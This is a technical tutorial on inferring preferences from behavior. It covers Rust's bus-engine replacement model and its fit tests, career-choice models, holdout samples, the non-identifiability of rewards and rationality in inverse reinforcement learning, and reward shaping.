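Economists often fit dynamic discrete choice models to predict the effects of policies that nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where taxes on new cars have been so high for so long that past data can't show what a lower tax would do. Economists there estimated car buyers' preferences and simulated the change. Economists can rarely test such predictions directly, so they rely on indirect checks, mainly likelihood ratio tests and tables of predicted and actual choices. They usually compute these on the same data they used to fit the model.

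### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

The field's standard example is *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987), which studied a single decision maker, Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month Zurcher decided whether to keep each bus's engine or replace it with a rebuilt one. Rust had ten years of monthly odometer readings and fitted his model to 104 buses, with 8,156 monthly decisions and 60 replacements.

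The state x is the mileage since the last replacement, sorted into 90 bins of 5,000 miles. Apart from unseen shocks, which lead to the usual softmax choice, the rewards are

keep: −c(x)

replace: −RC − c(0)

RC is the cost of a replacement, and c(x) is the monthly operating cost, including the goodwill that Zurcher thought a breakdown would lose. Rust had no data on c(x), so he tried several shapes. He fitted each one twice, once with a discount factor γ of 0.9999 and once with γ = 0, which describes a myopic manager who considers only the current month's costs. The table gives the total log-likelihood of Zurcher's choices.

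| Operating cost | Forward-looking | Myopic | Gain from looking ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic | −305.6 | −325.7 | 20.1 |
| Linear | −300.3 | −306.6 | 6.4 |
| Square root | −299.3 | −302.7 | 3.4 |
| Hyperbolic plus square root | −298.9 | −301.1 | 2.2 |
| Quadratic | −297.9 | −299.3 | 1.4 |
| Cubic | −296.5 | −296.4 | −0.1 |
| A separate cost for every bin | −261.6 | −261.6 | 0 |

With linear costs, the likelihood ratio statistic is twice the gain, or 12.8. Rust compares it with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom and rejects myopia. The p-value is about 0.0004 (his table prints 0.0035, apparently a misprint). *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?* (Ferrall, 2023) resolves some discrepancies in how Rust and later archives processed the data and finds essentially the same p-values.

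But the gain disappears as the cost function becomes more flexible. A myopic manager with sharply curved costs makes nearly the same choices as a patient one with linear costs. Rust acknowledges that choices can't determine γ unless the analyst restricts the reward.

Rust's other argument against myopia uses outside information. Zurcher supplied the actual cost of replacing an engine, which averaged $9,499 for the newer buses. Dividing this by the fitted RC gives the dollar value of one unit of cost in the model, which can't be estimated from choice data alone. Rust calculates that monthly operating costs rise by $3.75 for every 5,000 miles, so a bus at 300,000 miles costs $225 a month more to run than one with a new engine. For the myopic model, the same conversion gives a rise of about $126 per 5,000 miles, or roughly $7,500 a month at 300,000 miles. No manager would tolerate that for long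 when a replacement costs $9,499. This argument is more convincing than a gain of 6.4 nats that depends on the shape of the cost function.

### Comparison with unrestricted choice probabilities

The model in the last row of the table is equivalent to a direct behavior model, because a separate cost for every bin lets it match the observed share of replacements in each bin exactly. No model that uses the same bins can therefore have a higher likelihood on these data. Comparing another model's likelihood with this maximum tests whether that model's restrictions are compatible with the data.

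The linear forward-looking model's log-likelihood is 38.6 nats below the unrestricted model's, which gives a likelihood ratio statistic of 77.2. The linear model has two free parameters and the unrestricted model has 90, so the test seems to have 88 degrees of freedom. If the linear model were correct, the statistic would then average about 88, and the p-value is 0.79. Rust reports that this test rejects none of his cost functions. The test also doesn't reject the myopic linear model, whose statistic is 90.

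The test is weaker evidence of a good fit than it appears, because there are too few replacements for the number of bins. None of these buses went beyond about 387,000 miles on one engine, so at least 12 bins are empty, which leaves at most 76 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.44. No engine was replaced before about 121,000 miles, and the bins below that add little to the statistic. Excluding them too would give 52 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.01. With about one replacement per bin, the chi-square approximation is poor whichever bins are counted. An analyst today could simulate many replacement histories from the fitted model, refit both models to each, and see how often the statistic reaches 77.2.

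### Rust's other checks

Rust could not choose a cost function from fit alone, so he also asked Zurcher. Under the cubic model, the chance of replacement rises steeply beyond 300,000 miles. Under the quadratic model it falls after 350,000, and under the linear and square-root models it levels off at 7 or 8% a month. Few buses went that far, so the likelihood barely distinguishes these predictions. Zurcher chose the curves that level off. His answer was about the only evidence available, though people can be wrong about their own behavior.

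Rust then tested whether the unseen shocks are independent from month to month by checking whether last month's decision helps predict this month's. For the 37 buses bought in 1975, the forward-looking model passes (statistic 2.0, p = 0.15) and the myopic model fails badly (statistic 33.2), which is further evidence against myopia. But the forward-looking model also fails for the newer buses (p = 0.004) and for all the buses together (p = 0.000004). Rust suspects the cause is lasting differences between buses that the model leaves out. However, the added variable, last month's decision, is nonzero in at most 60 of the 8,156 months, so a few unusual months could decide the result.

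A third test checks whether the newer buses and the 1975 buses have the same parameters. The statistic is 85.5 with four degrees of freedom, which strongly rejects equality. But this statistic uses the full likelihood, which includes how far each bus was driven. The part from Zurcher's choices is only 8.6 with two degrees of freedom (p = 0.014). Most of the rejection therefore reflects different mileage, and the evidence that Zurcher perceived different costs is much weaker.

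Rust also compared the model's long-run behavior with the records. For the 1975 buses, the model predicts an average of 287,892 miles at replacement, while the actual average was 257,336. Rust notes that the gap is less than half the standard deviation of individual replacements, but it is 2.7 times the standard error of an average of 33 replacements. Some of the gap arises because the ten years of records leave out engines that were still running at the end. A free-running simulation of the same buses over the same months would be a fairer comparison.

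### Young men's careers

In *The Career Decisions of Young Men*, Keane and Wolpin (1997) applied this kind of model to many people choosing among several options. They used eleven years of data on young men from the 1979 cohort of the National Longitudinal Surveys, a long-running American study. Each year, a man in the model attends school, works in a white-collar or blue-collar job, serves in the military or stays at home. Schooling and work experience raise his later wages, so he has a reason to look ahead.

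Keane and Wolpin checked the fit by comparing the predicted and actual shares of men in each activity at each age and computing chi-square statistics for the differences. Their basic model reproduced the broad pattern, but its simulated men changed occupation too readily, and their school attendance fell too slowly with age. They then added features such as nonmonetary rewards for each occupation, costs of changing jobs or returning to school, a value for graduating, and loss of skills while out of work. They conclude that the extended model fits schooling, work, occupations and wages extremely well and gives reasonable forecasts of later work and wages.

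Detecting the problem with changes of occupation requires a table of transitions, which gives figures such as the share of white-collar workers who are still in white-collar jobs a year later. The share of workers in each occupation at each age can't reveal the problem, just as the total number of cards drawn from each deck can't show how often gamblers switch decks.

As with the drivers' reversals, correcting the mismatch doesn't identify its cause. Adding habit to the model, or making its lasting differences in talent larger, would also keep simulated men in the same occupation.

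### How the chi-square test works

The test sorts choices into cells, calculates how many the model expects in each, and adds up

Σ (actual − expected)² / expected

Suppose a survey covers 1,000 men aged 20.

| Activity | Expected | Actual | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| School | 300 | 340 | 5.3 |
| White-collar work | 100 | 80 | 4.0 |
| Blue-collar work | 350 | 340 | 0.3 |
| Military | 100 | 90 | 1.0 |
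| Home | 150 | 150 | 0 |

The total is 10.6. If the analyst had fixed the model in advance, they would compare this total with a chi-square distribution with four degrees of freedom, because any four of the five counts determine the fifth. A correct model would then produce a total above 10.6 about 3% of the time.

As in a posterior predictive check, fitting the model to the same data moves the expected counts closer to the actual ones, so the test statistic needs a different reference distribution. Suppose the survey covers different men at each of 11 ages, and the model gives each activity an appeal that doesn't vary with age. Each age has four free counts, for a total of 44. Maximum likelihood makes the model's overall total for each activity match the data exactly, which removes four degrees of freedom. The correct reference therefore has 40 degrees of freedom and a 5% threshold of 55.8.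 An analyst who mistakenly used 44 would set the threshold at 60.5 and accept a model with a statistic of 58, which should be rejected.

In a chi-square test of fit, subtracting one degree of freedom per parameter works when the parameters are fitted only to the cell counts. A dynamic model is also fitted to wages, individual histories and other details that the counts leave out, so its parameters don't adjust to the counts as closely. The right threshold therefore lies between the one with the subtraction and the one without it. Subtracting can even give a negative number of degrees of freedom, since a career model may have dozens of parameters but only four free choice shares at any one age.

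Andrews (1988), in *Chi-Square Diagnostic Tests for Econometric Models*, derived the large-sample distribution of the chi-square statistic for models with covariates and estimated parameters, including cases where the analyst uses the data to choose the cells. With covariates, the expected count in a cell is the sum of each person's predicted probability. The analyst computes the gap between the actual and expected count in each cell, estimates how the gaps would vary together if the model were correct and refitted to each new sample, and weights them accordingly. Andrews (1985), in *Random Cell Chi-Square Diagnostic Tests for Econometric Models*, adds that a rejection indicates the direction of the error. In the example above, the model predicts too few men in school and too many in white-collar jobs.

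Andrews's theory is for nondynamic models. When a study follows the same men from year to year, one man's choices at 20 and 21 are related, so the analyst can't just add up the statistics for different ages. Treating each man's whole history as one observation avoids this problem. Simulating data and refitting the model also works, but was hardly practical in the 1980s. One evaluation of the likelihood on all of Rust's bus data took about four minutes on an IBM PC, so 1,000 refits with 50 evaluations each would have taken about 139 days.

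### Should economists hold data out?

Keane and Wolpin improved their model after seeing where it failed, so its good fit to the same data is partly a result of the repairs. Wolpin later worked on this problem with the econometrician Frank Schorfheide. Schorfheide and Wolpin (2013), in *To Hold Out or Not to Hold Out*, begin with the case against holding data out. A government has tested one level of a school-attendance subsidy and wants to predict the effect of another. It has two models, with prior probabilities for each. The best prediction, ŷ*, averages the two models' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities given all the data. For squared error, any other prediction ŷ has

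expected loss(ŷ) = expected loss(ŷ*) + (ŷ − ŷ*)²

Ignoring some of the data generally moves the prediction away from ŷ*, and the loss can only grow.

The case for a holdout depends on who does the modeling. Schorfheide and Wolpin suppose the government hires two modelers, gives them all the data, and rewards each for a high marginal likelihood. Each modeler can then look at the data, adjust the model, and report only the final version's marginal likelihood. They represent such adjustments as a change to the prior. In the earlier scenery example, a prior centered on zero with a standard deviation of 5 gave a Bayes factor of 1.8. If the modeler sees the estimated weight and then uses a prior centered on it, with a standard deviation equal to its standard error, the Bayes factor becomes 64, although there is no new information about drivers. BIC doesn't prevent this exaggeration, because its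 penalty counts the parameters of the final model, not the versions the modeler tried and discarded.

Under the alternative arrangement, the government keeps some data back and rewards the modelers by the log score of their predictions for it. Since the log score is proper, they do best by reporting what they really expect. The cost is visible in the identity

log p(all data) = log p(fitting data) + log p(held-out data | fitting data)

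The government now learns only the last term, but computing the full Bayesian weights requires both terms. In a numerical example, withholding data still led to better decisions than giving the modelers the full sample. The best design withheld half the sample, giving the modelers data on only the subsidized families or only the unsubsidized ones, so that the models were tested across the policy change.

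The Bayesian argument is correct but assumes that someone wrote down every model and prior before seeing the data. Keane and Wolpin extended their basic model in response to its failures, and nobody can say afterwards what prior probability the extended model would have had.

The argument for holdouts also has gaps. The 50% figure comes from one example with two simple regressions and doesn't apply to a study of 40 drivers, where losing half the people might leave the weights too uncertain to be useful. A holdout also prevents exaggeration only if the modeler can't see it. Anyone can obtain the National Longitudinal Surveys, and a researcher who collects her own data is both the government and the modeler, so she can see the holdout too. Schorfheide and Wolpin (2012), in *On the Use of Holdout Samples for Model Selection*, claim only that a holdout can remove the incentive to exaggerate "in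 principle". Researchers also often find out what a model is missing by revising it after it fails, so a rule against revision would have left economists with the basic career model.

A researcher can reconcile these positions by setting test data aside until the model is final, scoring the model on those data once, and then refitting it to the full dataset. The final estimates use every observation, as the Bayesian wants.

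### What the two fields can borrow

IRL researchers could adopt several of these checks at little cost. In the pedestrian-crossing game, for example, a table of actual and predicted action shares by time remaining might show whether the simulated players hurry at the end as people do. Rust's test for dependence between successive choices also adapts easily. The analyst keeps the fitted values fixed and estimates one new number, α, on validation data:

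π(a | s, last action) ∝ exp(βQ(s, a) + α × [a is the last action])

If α is clearly different from zero, past actions contain information that the model lacks. This test takes seconds even for a neural-network reward, because it doesn't require solving the planning problem again. The dollar conversion is just as easy to adopt when the reward includes something with a known price. It can show that a model is wrong even if it predicts well, as when a route model implies that drivers would pay $200 to avoid a left turn.

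Economists have adopted methods from machine learning to solve larger problems. Rust's model has 90 states, but a model with five variables of 90 levels each would have 5.9 billion. Rawat and Rust describe replacing the table of values with a neural network trained to make the two sides of the Bellman equation match. They also see promise in combining an older two-step method from economics with temporal-difference learning, which updates a state's value from the next recorded state and so needs no explicit transition probabilities. The two-step method first estimates the choice probabilities directly, then finds a reward that accounts for them. Its first step therefore supplies a direct behavior model to compare the reward model with.

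Approximating the value function can also make a model fit badly. When the discount factor γ is 0.9999, adding 10 to the value of every state changes the mismatch between the two sides of the Bellman equation by only 0.001. A constant error like this is harmless, but an error that varies between states changes the predictions and could be mistaken for a fault in the reward. Rawat and Rust cite Nguyen (2025), who gets more accurate policies by measuring each state's mismatch relative to that of a reference state.

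Small problems with known answers help to catch such errors, and Zurcher's buses are now used this way. *Bus engine replacement* (2026), part of the documentation for the software package econirl, compares estimation methods on simulated records of 500 buses over 80 months, with 20 mileage bins and known costs. It reports how close each method's estimated costs and policy are to the true ones, so it is easy to spot a method that predicts replacements well but gets the costs wrong.

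## How a flexible rationality model hides errors in the reward

A model can predict well and get the reward wrong even when the software works correctly. If the reward leaves out a motive that affects people's choices, a flexible rationality model can often reproduce that motive's effect. The predictions improve, but the missing motive then looks like carelessness, impatience or a false belief.

### A walker, a short route and a dog

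A walker chooses between a short route and a long one. The short route is worth 2 units more to her, but on half her walks there is a dog on it, which lowers its value by 1.5 units. With β = 1, she takes the short route 88% of the time when there is no dog, because the value difference is 2. When the dog is there, the difference is 0.5 and she takes the short route 62% of the time.

An analyst who hasn't thought of dogs fits a reward containing only the gain from the short route. The table compares two versions of that model with the true model.

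| Model | Short route, no dog | Short route, dog | Loss in nats per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dog feature, one β (fitted at 0.55) | 75% | 75% | 0.561 |
| No dog feature, β = 1 normally and 0.25 near dogs | 88% | 62% | 0.514 |
| Dog costs 1.5, β = 1 everywhere | 88% | 62% | 0.514 |

Letting β fall near dogs restores all the predictive accuracy lost by omitting dogs from the reward. Every choice has the same probability under both of the last two models, so more data from these walks can't distinguish them, and both have reached the noise ceiling. The analyst would probably conclude that dogs make the walker careless.

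The two models lead to different advice. An app that used the reward without dogs would recommend the short route on every walk, because its gain is always positive. On a walk where the gain is 1, following that advice would leave her 0.5 units worse off.

Walks with other gains reveal the difference, which a random split of the original walks would never show. When the short route gains 4 and has a dog on it, the careless-choice model predicts that she takes it 73% of the time, while the true model predicts 92%. At a gain of 1, the predictions are 56% and 38%. They differ because a low β shrinks the value difference in proportion, whereas a dislike of dogs subtracts the same amount from every gain. On new walks past the dog, the careless-choice model's log-likelihood would be lower than the true model's by 0.12 nats per choice at a gain of 4 and 0.07 at a gain of 1.

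An even more flexible β that varied with both the dog and the gain could match the true model at every gain above 1.5. Below that, the walker usually avoids the route that the fitted reward ranks higher, but any β of zero or more gives that route a probability of at least 50%. The fitted β would stop at zero, which is a useful sign that the reward ranks the options in the wrong order.

### The same error in other parameters

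A lapse rate can also hide the reward's error about the dog. In a lapse model, the walker ignores the values on some share of walks and picks a route at random. A lapse rate of 68% near dogs reproduces the observed 62%. A false belief can produce the same figure. Suppose the reward includes a penalty of 10 for a dog bite, and the dog never bites. A walker who thinks it bites on 15% of walks expects an average penalty of 1.5 per walk. The table gives each model's prediction for walks past the dog.

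| Explanation | Gain of 1 | Gain of 2 | Gain of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| She dislikes the dog | 38% | 62% | 92% |
| β falls to 0.25 | 56% | 62% | 73% |
| She picks at random on 68% of walks | 57% | 62% | 66% |
| She wrongly expects a bite on 15% of walks | 38% | 62% | 92% |

Varying the gain separates the dislike from the two kinds of carelessness, but not from the false belief. To rule the false belief in or out, the analyst has to change what the walker knows, for instance by showing her that the dog is behind a fence. She should then take the short route more often if she was afraid of a bite, but will keep avoiding that route if she can't stand the barking.

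Discounting can compensate for a waiting penalty that is missing from the reward. A person who is indifferent between 5 units now and 10 units after a five-step wait may not discount at all but dislike waiting, with a penalty of 1 unit per step. A model without that penalty fits the same choice with γ = 0.87, since 0.87⁵ is about 0.5. If the delayed reward is raised to 20, it is worth 15 now under the penalty model but about 10 under the discounting model. The first model therefore predicts that the person would turn down 12 units now and wait, while the second predicts that they would take the 12.

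Planning depth can also hide errors in the reward. If the model assigns everyone a reward for reaching a café, a walker who never heads for it from three streets away looks like someone who plans only two streets ahead. That explanation fails if she also walks past the café when it is on the next corner.

A wrong β that is the same everywhere only rescales the reward, but these errors change which actions are best under the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate derive exact conditions for how far a person's behavior can depart from each standard behavioral model before the analyst draws wrong conclusions about the reward. Observing several people can help. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) infers one reward and a separate unknown discount factor for each demonstrator, and reports that both are identifiable in many applications. It assumes that all demonstrators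 share the reward, so a dislike of waiting that only some of them have would still be a problem.

### Why simplicity doesn't select the right explanation

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the simplest explanation of someone's behavior would not give the right reward. They call the rationality model a planner, p, and treat it as a function that turns any reward R into a policy. A pair (p, R) fits the person's policy π if p(R) = π.

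Without restrictions on the planner, every reward fits. For any R, there is a planner that ignores its input and always returns π. The usual response to this kind of result is to prefer simple explanations, so Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it (its Kolmogorov complexity). They then construct three absurd pairs that all fit:

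- a planner that always returns π, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a planner that maximizes immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that minimizes immediate reward, with the negative of that reward

None of the three absurd pairs can be much more complex than the simplest pair that fits. Any program for a pair that fits can generate π by running the planner on the reward, and a few more lines of code turn π into any of the three. The second pair resembles the reward log π(a | s)/β, which turns any direct behavior model into a reward model.

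A similar argument shows that simplicity cannot be used to distinguish a sensible reward from its opposite. If a planner and a reward fit the behavior, the negative of that reward fits equally well when paired with a planner that first flips the sign of its input, and the two flips add very little code. In a softmax model, this means changing the sign of both β and the reward, which leaves every probability unchanged. Analysts rule out the flipped version by requiring β to be positive, an assumption so natural that it is easy to forget it doesn't come from the data.

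Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, the remaining claim that the pair people would consider reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones. They argue that a reasonable pair has to specify the size of every bias, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is smaller for wine. They also point out that judgments of what is rational vary between cultures, between people and within one person, so a particular judgment contains information that the behavior doesn't. Finally, nobody has found a simple procedure for separating preferences from biases, despite a long search.

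The theorem assumes that the analyst knows the environment and the person's whole policy, so more data would not help. It also assumes a "reasonable" programming language, in which operations such as flipping a sign or taking a maximum need only short programs. One could design a language in which the true pair has the shortest program, but that would require knowing the true pair.

Pairs of "comparable" complexity can still differ greatly in probability. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program length halves a pair's probability, so a pair that needs ten more bits is about 1,000 times less likely. The prior could therefore strongly favor the right reward over its opposite. But the size and even the direction of that advantage would depend on the programming language, which has nothing to do with the person.

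Other measures of simplicity don't obviously help either. Penalizing only the reward's complexity favors the first absurd pair, whose reward is zero, and penalizing only the planner's complexity favors the other two. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that counting running time as well as program length doesn't solve the problem. They also expect that requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude only these pairs and still allow other absurd ones.

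None of this shows that ordinary reward models are wrong. No route analyst considers every possible planner, and a model with soft values and four road features excludes all three absurd pairs. The theorem shows that these exclusions come from the analyst's assumptions, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. The dog example is more worrying in practice because one extra parameter, which many analysts would consider reasonable, was enough to hide the error.

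Evidence about how a person decides may help where choices alone do not. In an example from the paper, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think that her cards will win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he will. The two rewards are exact opposites and lead to the same action, but in the first case she calculates odds from her cards, and in the second she studies Bob's behavior. An observer who could see her reasoning would know what she wanted, provided they understood what each step meant.

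### Learning the planner from simulated demonstrators

One reply to the theorem is to add a few weak assumptions and learn the planner from data. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) assume that people plan in the same way in similar environments. This assumption does not rule out the reversed reward, so they also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the analyst knows the person's reward in some of the tasks.

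They represented the planner with a value iteration network, a neural network built to imitate the repeated value calculations in planning. They tested it on 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares had rewards or penalties. The 12 simulated demonstrators included an optimal planner and others that were short-sighted, discounted inconsistently, or were too confident or too cautious about slipping off course. Each type had a version with softmax noise and one without. Each experiment used 8,000 demonstrated policies. When the method relied on known rewards, 7,000 of these came with their rewards.

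The researchers then planned optimally for each inferred reward and measured how much of the maximum true reward the plan earned. They also measured how often each fitted model predicted the demonstrator's action on grids with the same rewards but different walls. The table gives the results.

| Planner | Reward earned, average of 12 demonstrators | Reward earned, optimal demonstrator | Accuracy on new maps, optimal demonstrator |
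|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to plan optimally | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Network trained to be Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Network learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Network learned jointly with the reward, starting from optimal planning | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Network learned jointly with the reward, without that start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
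| Exact soft planning, nothing learned | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

The last two rows show the problem most clearly. For the optimal demonstrator, the most flexible method predicted actions on new maps best, but the reward it inferred was almost useless. Exact soft planning inferred a nearly perfect reward, even though its predictions were the worst, barely better than choosing at random among the five actions. Selecting the method with the best accuracy on new maps would therefore have selected the worst reward. The paper reports accuracy and not log-likelihood on the new maps, so ranking the methods by log-likelihood might give a different order.

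The most flexible method's failure looks more like the first absurd pair than like a reversed reward. A fully reversed reward would have led to heavy losses, but the method's earnings were near zero. They were also exactly 2.6% for each of the 12 demonstrators, which suggests that the learned reward contained hardly any information about what the demonstrators wanted, and that the network accounted for their behavior in some other way.

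Starting from an optimal planner raised the average from 2.6% to 86.4%. This supports the idea that a weak assumption about rationality can make the problem solvable, at least when the assumption is roughly true, as it was for most of these demonstrators.

Shah and colleagues conclude that learning the planner beats assuming the wrong one, but that the inaccuracy of a neural planner outweighs the benefit. The table supports the second conclusion only for the six demonstrators without softmax noise, for whom exact soft planning earned 96% on average and the two successful learning methods each earned about 87%. For the six noisy demonstrators, exact soft planning earned only 48%, while the learning methods earned 86% and 92%. Since real people are noisy, the results are more encouraging for learned planners than the paper's summary suggests. However, all the demonstrators were simulated, and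 each used the same planner in thousands of similar tasks. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

### Rationality that varies by state or by feature

Newer models allow β to vary in order to describe people better, and they face the same problem as the analyst of the walker. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, makes β a weighted sum of features of the state, just like the reward:

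P(ξ) ∝ exp( Σ β(s) r(s) ), summed over the states s in the trajectory ξ

Only the product β(s)r(s) affects the probabilities, so for one person this is an ordinary trajectory model with that product as the reward. If β and the reward use the same features, swapping their weights doesn't change any prediction. For example, the model would make the same predictions for a person who cares only about scenery and chooses carefully on wide roads as for one who cares only about wide roads and chooses carefully where there is scenery.

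Lerner's remedy is to fit several people at once, with a common reward and individual βs. That is reasonable in an experiment where everyone has the same instructions, but risky for walkers, because if only some of them dislike dogs, a common reward means the difference shows up in β again. Lerner planned to test the model on recordings of 88 people playing Overcooked but did not run those experiments, so there is no evidence yet that it predicts people better or recovers better rewards. The generalized entropy model of route choice has a similar ambiguity, because drivers who seem random at complicated junctions may simply dislike some of the turns.

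*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives each reward feature its own coefficient βᵢ for how much attention the person pays to it. The probability of a trajectory then depends on βᵢ and the feature's reward weight θᵢ only through their product. If someone guides a robot arm past a laptop at widely varying distances, they may not mind how close the arm gets (θᵢ near zero), or they may have been concentrating on keeping a coffee cup upright (βᵢ near zero). The paper points out that the demonstrations can't distinguish these two explanations.

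The method looks for features that vary more between demonstrations than they would if the person were controlling them. The robot then tells the person which feature it is uncertain about and asks for new demonstrations with that feature in mind. A language model first removes features that people are unlikely to care about. This filtering is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

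Twelve people tried this on a real robot arm. On a scale where 1 is roughly the gap between the best and worst available trajectories, the inferred reward improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature. It got worse by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance and by 0.016 when the robot only showed what it had learned. The differences are statistically clear (p < 0.001) but small. The robot always named the right feature, and the naming condition was the only one in which the fitting procedure assumed that people had attended to it. The study therefore shows that a correct question helps, but it does not show that the robot can reliably find one.

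### Low β as a warning

If analysts keep β constant and omit a feature, the omission usually makes people look more random. The walker's single fitted β was 0.55, compared with 1 on walks without a dog. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) infer β together with the reward weights and treat a β that is low under every possible set of weights as a sign that the reward lacks something. β has a definite value only if the size of the weights is fixed.

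In one experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's reward had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led to a high β and the right weights. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the reward had no feature for, β was low whatever the weights.

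The warning failed in two other scenarios. In one, which used a different starting position, some of the movements that kept the cup away from the person also kept it away from the laptop. The method then inferred, with a high β, that those people cared about the laptop. The laptop feature accounted for the effect of the missing feature, as travel time did when distance was left out. The other scenario was closer to a false alarm. People who tried to keep the cup near the table lowered it gradually, while the optimal movement under the robot's definition lowered it at once. The method reached no clear answer from single demonstrations, but it inferred the right weights from all 12 together.

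The same idea worked when people corrected the robot while it was moving. In a study with 12 more participants, the robot learned less from a correction if β was low. This reduced errors when people corrected something the reward did not cover (p = 0.001) and made no detectable difference when the reward covered it.

A low β can also mean that people are careless, that the task is difficult or that the planner is wrong. It is most informative when the analyst has a comparison, such as the same people's β in a task where the reward is known. It works as an overall warning only if β is the same in every state. If β can fall wherever the model fits badly, the overall fit looks good and the only warning is the low β in those states.

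### Testing for absorbed errors

The analyst can look for that pattern by fitting β separately under conditions that should not affect how carefully people choose. These include the presence of dogs, the weather, the type of road and anything else recorded in the data but missing from the reward. If β falls from 1 to 0.25 near dogs, that is a reason to try adding a dog feature to the reward before concluding that dogs distract people.

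The next step is to fit both explanations at once. For the walker, let g be the gain from the short route, and let d be 1 if there is a dog and 0 if not. Then

log-odds of the short route = b₀g + b₁gd + cd

Carelessness near dogs makes b₁ negative, and dislike of dogs makes c negative. The original walks all had a gain of 2, so they determine only that 2b₁ + c = −1.5. Carelessness alone (b₁ = −0.75) and dislike alone (c = −1.5) fit equally well, as does any mixture that satisfies this equation. With 100 walks past the dog at a gain of 1 and another 100 at a gain of 4, the analyst could estimate β near dogs with a standard error of about 0.14, which is easily small enough to distinguish a β of 1 from a β of 0.25. If the analyst can't arrange such walks, using the most extreme gains as the held-out test set helps.

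Refitting the reward under several planners shows which of its weights depend on the choice of planner, as the penalty for each extra link did in the Borlänge route models. In the original dog data, a model with a dog feature estimates the dog penalty at 1.5 if β is constant, but allows any value from 0 to 1.5 if β may fall near dogs. Stable weights are reassuring only if the planners differ in relevant ways. Three planners that all assume the walker knows the dog is harmless would produce similar weights and could all be wrong.

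Sharing β across conditions keeps it from absorbing the dog's effect on behavior, because only the reward can then differ between conditions. But if the walker doesn't mind dogs and is only distracted by them, the fitted reward will wrongly include a dislike of dogs worth 1.5 units. The analyst can't tell from the original walks whether β should be shared, but could measure the walker's consistency near dogs in a task with a known reward, such as choosing between two cash payments while a dog is in view. If the walker chooses as consistently as usual, a shared β is justified, at least for decisions of similar difficulty.

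## What a better fit says about the reward

The walker's fitted β could absorb her dislike of dogs because the analyst had the wrong rationality model. But even if the analyst knew exactly how she plans and how consistently she chooses, the likelihood would still depend on her reward only through her action probabilities, and many rewards produce the same probabilities.

### A reward that always fits

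Setting the reward to (1/β) log π(a | s) turns a direct behavior model π into a reward model. If π gives every action some probability, this reward reproduces π exactly, with a soft value of zero in every state. Some reward therefore fits any such behavior perfectly, including that of someone who picks roads by rolling dice.

Rawat and Rust show how this log-policy reward relates to the true one. If the person really follows the soft model with reward r, then (1/β) log π(a | s) equals Q(s, a) − V(s), which is

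r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − V(s)

The log-policy reward is thus the true reward plus a term that counts future value as immediate reward. For example, it rewards the act of turning onto a road that leads somewhere good.

Any other function h of the state can take the place of V:

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s)

This change is called potential-based shaping. The reward it subtracts when the person leaves a state cancels the reward it added when she arrived, so it lowers every Q(s, a) in a state by the same amount, h(s). The differences between the actions' Q-values stay the same, and so do the action probabilities.

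Kang restates Magnac and Thesmar's 2002 theorem that behavior determines the reward only up to shaping, no matter how rich the data. In Zurcher's problem, for example, 90 mileage bins and two actions give 180 unknown rewards but only 90 independent choice probabilities. The 90 numbers left undetermined are the values of the shaping function h. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour add that the reward can take any value at states and actions that people never reach.

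### The same fit and different predictions

Shaping is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. Suppose a driver can turn left to a square, from which one road leads home, or turn right and go straight home. Let β = 1 and ignore discounting. The table compares the true reward with three others that fit the driver's trips equally well. The last column gives each reward's prediction after the city builds an underpass that takes the left turn straight home, bypassing the square.

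| Reward | Left turn | Right turn | Road home from the square | Turn left now | Turn left after the underpass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1 | −2 | −1 | 50% | 73% |
| Shaped, with h = 3 at the square | 2 | −2 | −4 | 50% | 98% |
| Shaped, with h = −3 at the square | −4 | −2 | 2 | 50% | 12% |
| Log-policy reward | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

On the old network, all four rewards score −0.69 nats per choice between the turns, so no number of held-out trips there can distinguish them. On the new network, if drivers respond as the true reward predicts, the first reward scores −0.58, the second −1.09, the third −1.59, and the log-policy reward −0.69.

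In a simulation that Rawat and Rust describe, Fu and colleagues (2018) trained a four-legged robot to walk and then disabled two of its legs. The policy learned by GAIL failed completely, while the reward learned by adversarial IRL let the robot learn to crawl. Adversarial IRL estimates h alongside the reward and then discards it. The proof that this works assumes that outcomes are certain and that the reward depends only on the state. A toll on one of several turns would violate the second assumption.

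Adding the same amount to every step's reward changes nothing if all trips have the same number of steps, but *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* points out that it matters when the number of steps varies. In a route model, for example, an extra −0.1 per road makes drivers avoid routes with many junctions.

### Which errors in the behavioral model are harmless

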